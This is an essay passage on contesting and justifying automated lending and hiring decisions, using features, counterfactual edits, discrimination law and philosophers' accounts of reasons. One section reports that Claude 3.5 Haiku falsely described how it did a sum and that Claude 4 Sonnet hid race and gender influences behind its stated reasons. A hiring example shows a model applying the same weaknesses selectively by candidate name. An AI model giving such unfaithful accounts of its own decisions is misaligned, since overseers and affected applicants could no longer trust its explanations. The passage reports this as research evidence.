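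Vredenburgh argues that people need to know why anyone considers a feature relevant in order to contest a decision. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the employers used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment law. Vredenburgh thinks an applicant like Behm whose father was not a lawyer would probably not have complained.

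She makes the same point about employers who check credit scores. A rejected candidate who learns that her credit score counted against her is unlikely to know that the employer used it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. "Several short jobs" is much more informative than "red", but the borrower would still have to guess whether the jobs are supposed to indicate an unsteady income, a habit of abandoning commitments, or something else. She would answer each of these concerns differently.

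Sometimes people can contest a decision without an explanation of how their own case was decided. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had earned too much in a given fortnight for the benefits they received. The algorithm divided each person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefits. The algorithm would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, and she might be sent a debt notice by mistake. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had handled their file.

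That method was a simple rule, and anyone with seasonal work could see what was wrong with it. The car lender's neural network uses a rule that nobody wrote down. Vredenburgh would let the lender explain such a system's decisions with a simpler rule that approximates the model. Features could improve on this, because an engineer can test them in the model itself.

### From "it lowered your score" to "you were rightly refused"

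Suppose the lender wants to defend its refusal as well as describe it. Its argument might run:

- The short-jobs feature lowered her score by 0.9, and the model would have approved the loan without it.
- She really did have several short jobs.
- Borrowers with several short jobs are less likely to repay.
- It is fair to hold this against her.
- The lender is entitled to refuse loans on this ground.
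- Therefore the lender was right to refuse her.

The engineer's experiments support only the argument's first premise. The borrower's payslips can confirm or refute the second. The other premises need support from elsewhere, and if any of them is false, the argument fails even though every measurement was correct.

Testing the claim about repayment requires records of past borrowers. In an invented set of 1,000 borrowers with several short jobs, 110 (11 per cent) defaulted, compared with 5 per cent of other borrowers. The difference comes entirely from the 400 who had been dismissed from their jobs, 80 of whom (20 per cent) defaulted. The other 600 had worked on contracts that ended, and 30 of them (5 per cent) defaulted. A construction worker whose contracts ended is therefore no riskier than the average borrower without short jobs, but the feature responds to her in the same way as to someone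 with four dismissals.

The engineer could help test relevance by switching off the feature for several thousand past borrowers and checking whether the model then predicted their repayments less accurately. If it did, the feature would carry useful information about borrowers in general, and she could repeat the test on construction workers alone. The test is limited, however, because the lender only knows whether the people it approved repaid. If its loan officers used to turn away most applicants with short jobs, the few they accepted may have been unusually safe in other ways.

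Even a very accurate predictor may be unfair to use. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training biographies, and the researchers removed it anyway. People may have short jobs because they are young, have recently arrived in the country or have to care for a relative, so a lender that counts short jobs is indirectly counting those circumstances. Some people think a lender treats applicants fairly as long as it judges each by her real risk, while others think it should not penalise them for things they couldn't choose. Measuring the model cannot show which view is right.

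But measurements can show where a defence is needed. Vredenburgh explains that American discrimination law deals with hidden motives by using statistical patterns to identify practices that the employer must then justify. Under one official rule of thumb, there is evidence of discrimination if an employer hires from a protected group at 80 per cent or less of the rate for the most successful group. If a lender approved 60 per cent of White applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants, the second rate would be 70 per cent of the first, and on an equivalent test the lender would have to justify its practice. An engineer could switch off features one at a time to find which of them produced most of the gap, so the lender would know what it had to defend.

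Whether the lender is entitled to apply the rule depends on the law and its own policies. A private lender can usually turn down a bad risk. A benefits office usually has to pay a claimant who meets the statutory conditions, even if a model correctly predicts that she will be expensive to support. The same feature could therefore affect two scores in the same way but be acceptable in one office and not the other. To support this part of its argument, the car lender would have to produce a lending policy that covers job history and name someone with the power to adopt it.

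The lender also has to defend the weight it gives to short jobs, which took 0.9 off the borrower's score while her savings added 0.6. Even if both are relevant, she could argue that regular savings are better evidence of how she handles money. Training produced those weights, so nobody at the lender has claimed that the balance is right.

A lender could avoid this work by defending the model as a whole, the level at which Huang and Grote apply justification. It could argue that the model predicts default better than its loan officers did, treats different groups equally well and operates under a lawful policy. The refusal would then be justified even if nobody could defend each feature separately. The argument is serious because any workable lending rule will be wrong about some people. But once an engineer finds that one feature misjudges construction workers, the model's good average record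 doesn't excuse leaving the fault in place.

It is easier to use a feature to challenge a loan refusal than to defend one. If an engineer found that a proxy for race had decided a case, the applicant would only need to add that the law forbids lenders from counting race against her. A lender defending the refusal has to establish every step of its argument.

### Whether the model acted for a reason

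People can act for bad reasons, so the lender might claim only that short jobs were the model's reason for the refusal, even if they don't justify it.

On Vredenburgh's account, agents take their motivating reasons to count in favour of what they do. By that standard, the short-jobs feature is closer to the town hall official's tiredness than to her rule about the pavement. The feature changed the score, but a room's temperature also changes whether a thermostat turns on the heating, and we don't suppose that the thermostat regards cold as a reason to heat the room. To call the feature the model's reason, the lender would have to show that the model takes short jobs to count in favour of refusal. Taylor thinks it is a mistake even to look for this. She compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her.

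Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, is less demanding. He relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can often guess its next move without knowing how its program works, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

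Zerilli argues that an explanation in this form is often good enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, provided it tracks the system's behaviour. It can be incomplete, and it need not describe how the system computed its answer. He accepts that some cases require a deeper explanation.

Explained in this way, the model refused the borrower because it "believed" she changed jobs often and "wanted" to avoid defaults. The description may sound like a figure of speech, but it leads to predictions that an engineer can test against a duller alternative, that the feature merely detects wording about changing jobs:

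| Change to her page | If the model acts like someone trying to avoid defaults | If the feature detects wording about job changes |
|---|---|---|
| She lists one job instead of four | Higher score | Higher score |
| She adds that two of the employers were the same firm | Higher score | Little change |
| She adds that each contract ended on schedule, with the next one already signed | Higher score | Lower score, because the page mentions more endings |

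The engineer in the car loan example made only the change to a single job, and the result fits both descriptions. If the model behaved like a detector of wording on the other two tests, it would be misleading to tell the borrower that the model had judged her work unstable.

Readable features make it easier to apply the intentional stance to neural networks. One objection has been that a network's internal quantities often correspond to nothing in ordinary language, so nobody can say what its supposed beliefs are about. A feature's label suggests what a belief is about, and the engineer can check this by editing the page. The objection still applies to any part of a decision that depends on the unlabelled remainder of the network's computation.

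Zerilli's standard also risks misleading individual applicants. Suppose an explanation based on unstable work correctly predicts the model's decision on 95 files out of 100, but the neighbourhood wording decides the other five. Those five applicants would receive a plausible but incorrect explanation. Vredenburgh, who also accepts approximate explanations, discusses the concern that they could give people an illusion of understanding. The lender could find those five cases by testing the features on each refused applicant's own file.

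Taylor suggests that an automated system may have reasons by proxy, because its decisions can reflect the reasons of the company that uses it. The car lender's reason for using the model was to avoid lending to people who would not repay. But nobody there had considered whether short jobs should count, so short jobs were not the lender's reason for refusing this borrower.

The feature could become a reason later. Once the engineer has found it, the lender's credit committee can discuss it, look at the repayment records and decide whether to keep it. If the committee keeps it because members think short jobs are a sign of risk, then later refusals do rest on something that someone at the lender considers a reason to refuse. The lender refused this borrower before that discussion. It could honestly write, "We have since reviewed this factor and we stand by it," but not that it refused her because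 it considered short jobs a risk.

### Asking the model itself

If the score came from a language model, the lender could ask the model to explain the refusal. An answer such as "I counted her four short jobs against her" sounds much more like a motivating reason than a number in an engineer's table does.

The evidence so far gives reason not to rely on a model's explanations of its own outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had done a sum, and Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or gender in the hiring cases where they had changed its recommendation. In both cases, the model's explanation left out information inside the model that had affected its output.

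Developers could try to train a model to describe its own decisions more accurately. They could switch off a feature, record how the score changed, and reward the model when its description correctly predicted that change. They would need to test it on kinds of decisions that were not in its training, because a model might learn which factors usually matter in loan applications and recite those even to an applicant whose case was unusual.

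If the training worked and the model's reports were always accurate, the borrower could easily learn what caused the decision, but accuracy alone would not turn those causes into reasons. A loan officer who has learned about his own prejudices might truthfully say, "I marked him down because of his accent." He is reporting an influence on his decision, though he did not take the accent to count in favour of refusing the loan.

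A better sign would be that the model's report and its decision both changed in response to an objection. The lender could tell the model that the borrower's contracts had all ended on schedule. A model that treated short jobs as evidence of unreliability should then both stop citing them and raise her score. If it conceded the point but gave her the same score, the concession would have had no connection with the decision. Even a model that passed this test might only be acting as if it had reasons. That would probably satisfy Zerilli, but not someone who thinks an agent must really believe something to act for a reason.

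None of this would show whether the refusal was right. Even if a model could sincerely count short jobs against people, it could still be wrong about construction workers.

### The comparison with human officials

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a 2019 paper by Zerilli and three colleagues, argues that people may be holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

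A loan officer, for example, might take a liking to an applicant in a good suit within a few seconds, approve the loan, and later sincerely explain that the applicant's income was adequate. Applicants and courts accept explanations like this without asking what happened in the officer's brain. If such explanations are good enough from a person, it seems inconsistent to demand features and circuits from a model.

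Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, according to Taylor. They argued in 2022 that people should demand more transparency from automated systems than from one another. One argument for this is that people design the systems and can inspect and change them. An employer can't directly remove a loan officer's prejudice, but it can remove a feature from a model or train a new one, so it bears more responsibility for any prejudice it leaves in the model.

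Another argument is that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires can leave out what matters most. In 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led an automatic control system to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators needed to know that the system relied on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply would be fair, but it would leave out this fact about the design. Similarly, saying "the model believed she changed jobs often" would not reveal that any mention of a temp agency activates the feature.

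Comparing the transparency of officials and models is misleading unless causes and justification are treated separately. People demand less information about the causes of a decision from an official than from a model, since an official doesn't have to show what went on in her head, but they demand more justification. The town hall official who refused the café owner's tables had to cite a rule about the pavement, and the owner could appeal to someone who would decide whether the rule applied. The car loan letter describes what caused the lender to refuse the borrower in far more detail than most loan officers could give about their own decisions, but it doesn't justify the refusal. To meet the standard set for human officials, the lender would have to add a justification.

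Giving reasons can also change how people decide. If an official tells one builder that completed contracts won't count against him, the next builder can quote her, and she may feel bound to treat both alike. A letter about a feature has no such effect on a model that has finished training. Unless someone at the lender changes the model, it will score the next builder's page as if nobody had written the letter.

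### Supplying what is missing

One proposal is to build systems that give reasons with their recommendations, so that the person making the final decision can assess those reasons. Instead of a score of −0.7, a loan officer might see, "Refuse: four jobs in three years suggest an unsteady income, and the loan needs a payment every month." If the borrower is a builder and the officer knows that frequent job changes are normal in that trade, she can reject the argument. If she accepts it and refuses the loan, it becomes her own motivating reason, and the borrower can dispute it with her.

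This would work only if the officer had the time and the authority to disagree. The stated reasons might also have little to do with the recommendation. A true and sufficient reason can justify a refusal even if it played no part in the model's calculation, but the system might look for reasons selectively. In the hiring example, the model noted the same two weaknesses in a résumé under both names and treated them as decisive only for Todd Baker. An officer who read only his file would have seen two reasonable concerns and no sign that the model had excused them in another candidate.

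The lender could use internal features and altered files to catch this. Before showing the officer a reason, it could switch off the matching feature and check that the recommendation weakened. It could also run the file with a different name or address and check whether the system still treated the same facts as decisive. After both checks, the officer would still have to judge for herself whether an unsteady income is a good enough ground for refusal.

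According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò propose that organisations publish a system's goals, the values and trade-offs built into its design, the benchmarks for its success, and how well it meets its objectives in use. The aim is to let people assess whether the system's decisions are justified.

For the car lender, this could reveal a hidden choice. Suppose its cut-off of zero leads it to refuse 300 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom it estimates 60 would have defaulted and 240 would have repaid. With a cut-off of −0.5, it would refuse 150, of whom 45 would have defaulted and 105 would have repaid. The lender would then have 15 more defaults, but it would also lend to 135 more people who would repay. People can debate whether that trade is worthwhile only if the lender publishes the figures.

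These figures are direct evidence of whether the lender's rule is fair, which no list of features can show. They would help this borrower less, because her score of −0.7 would fall below either cut-off and a statement about the whole system wouldn't mention short jobs. A lender might also sincerely publish a commitment to equal treatment while its model lowered scores for wording typical of one neighbourhood. The features can help check whether the model does what its owners say it is for.

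Others would put less effort into explanations. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025), as the MINT research group summarises it, that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, for instance, she thinks that is enough to act on without first working out why. This approach has the advantage of not depending on feature labels or on whether a model can have reasons. But an unfair pattern across thousands of loans doesn't show that a particular borrower should have got hers. The approach also wouldn't help a builder whose contracts the model had misread if the overall pattern was fair.

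Few borrowers could combine all this information on their own. Vredenburgh thinks institutions should provide free experts and advocates, partly because someone who sees many cases can notice what no single applicant could. She quotes Vi Simpson, an Indiana state senator, who described how people received notices of "failure to cooperate" after the state automated its welfare system, and no longer had a caseworker to call who could tell them which paper or signature was missing.

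An advocate for borrowers could do more with letters that name features than any one borrower could. If 40 builders brought her refusal letters that all mentioned several short jobs, she could ask the lender for the repayment records of builders whose contracts had ended on schedule. The lender would then have to show that these builders default more often than other borrowers, or stop counting those jobs against them.
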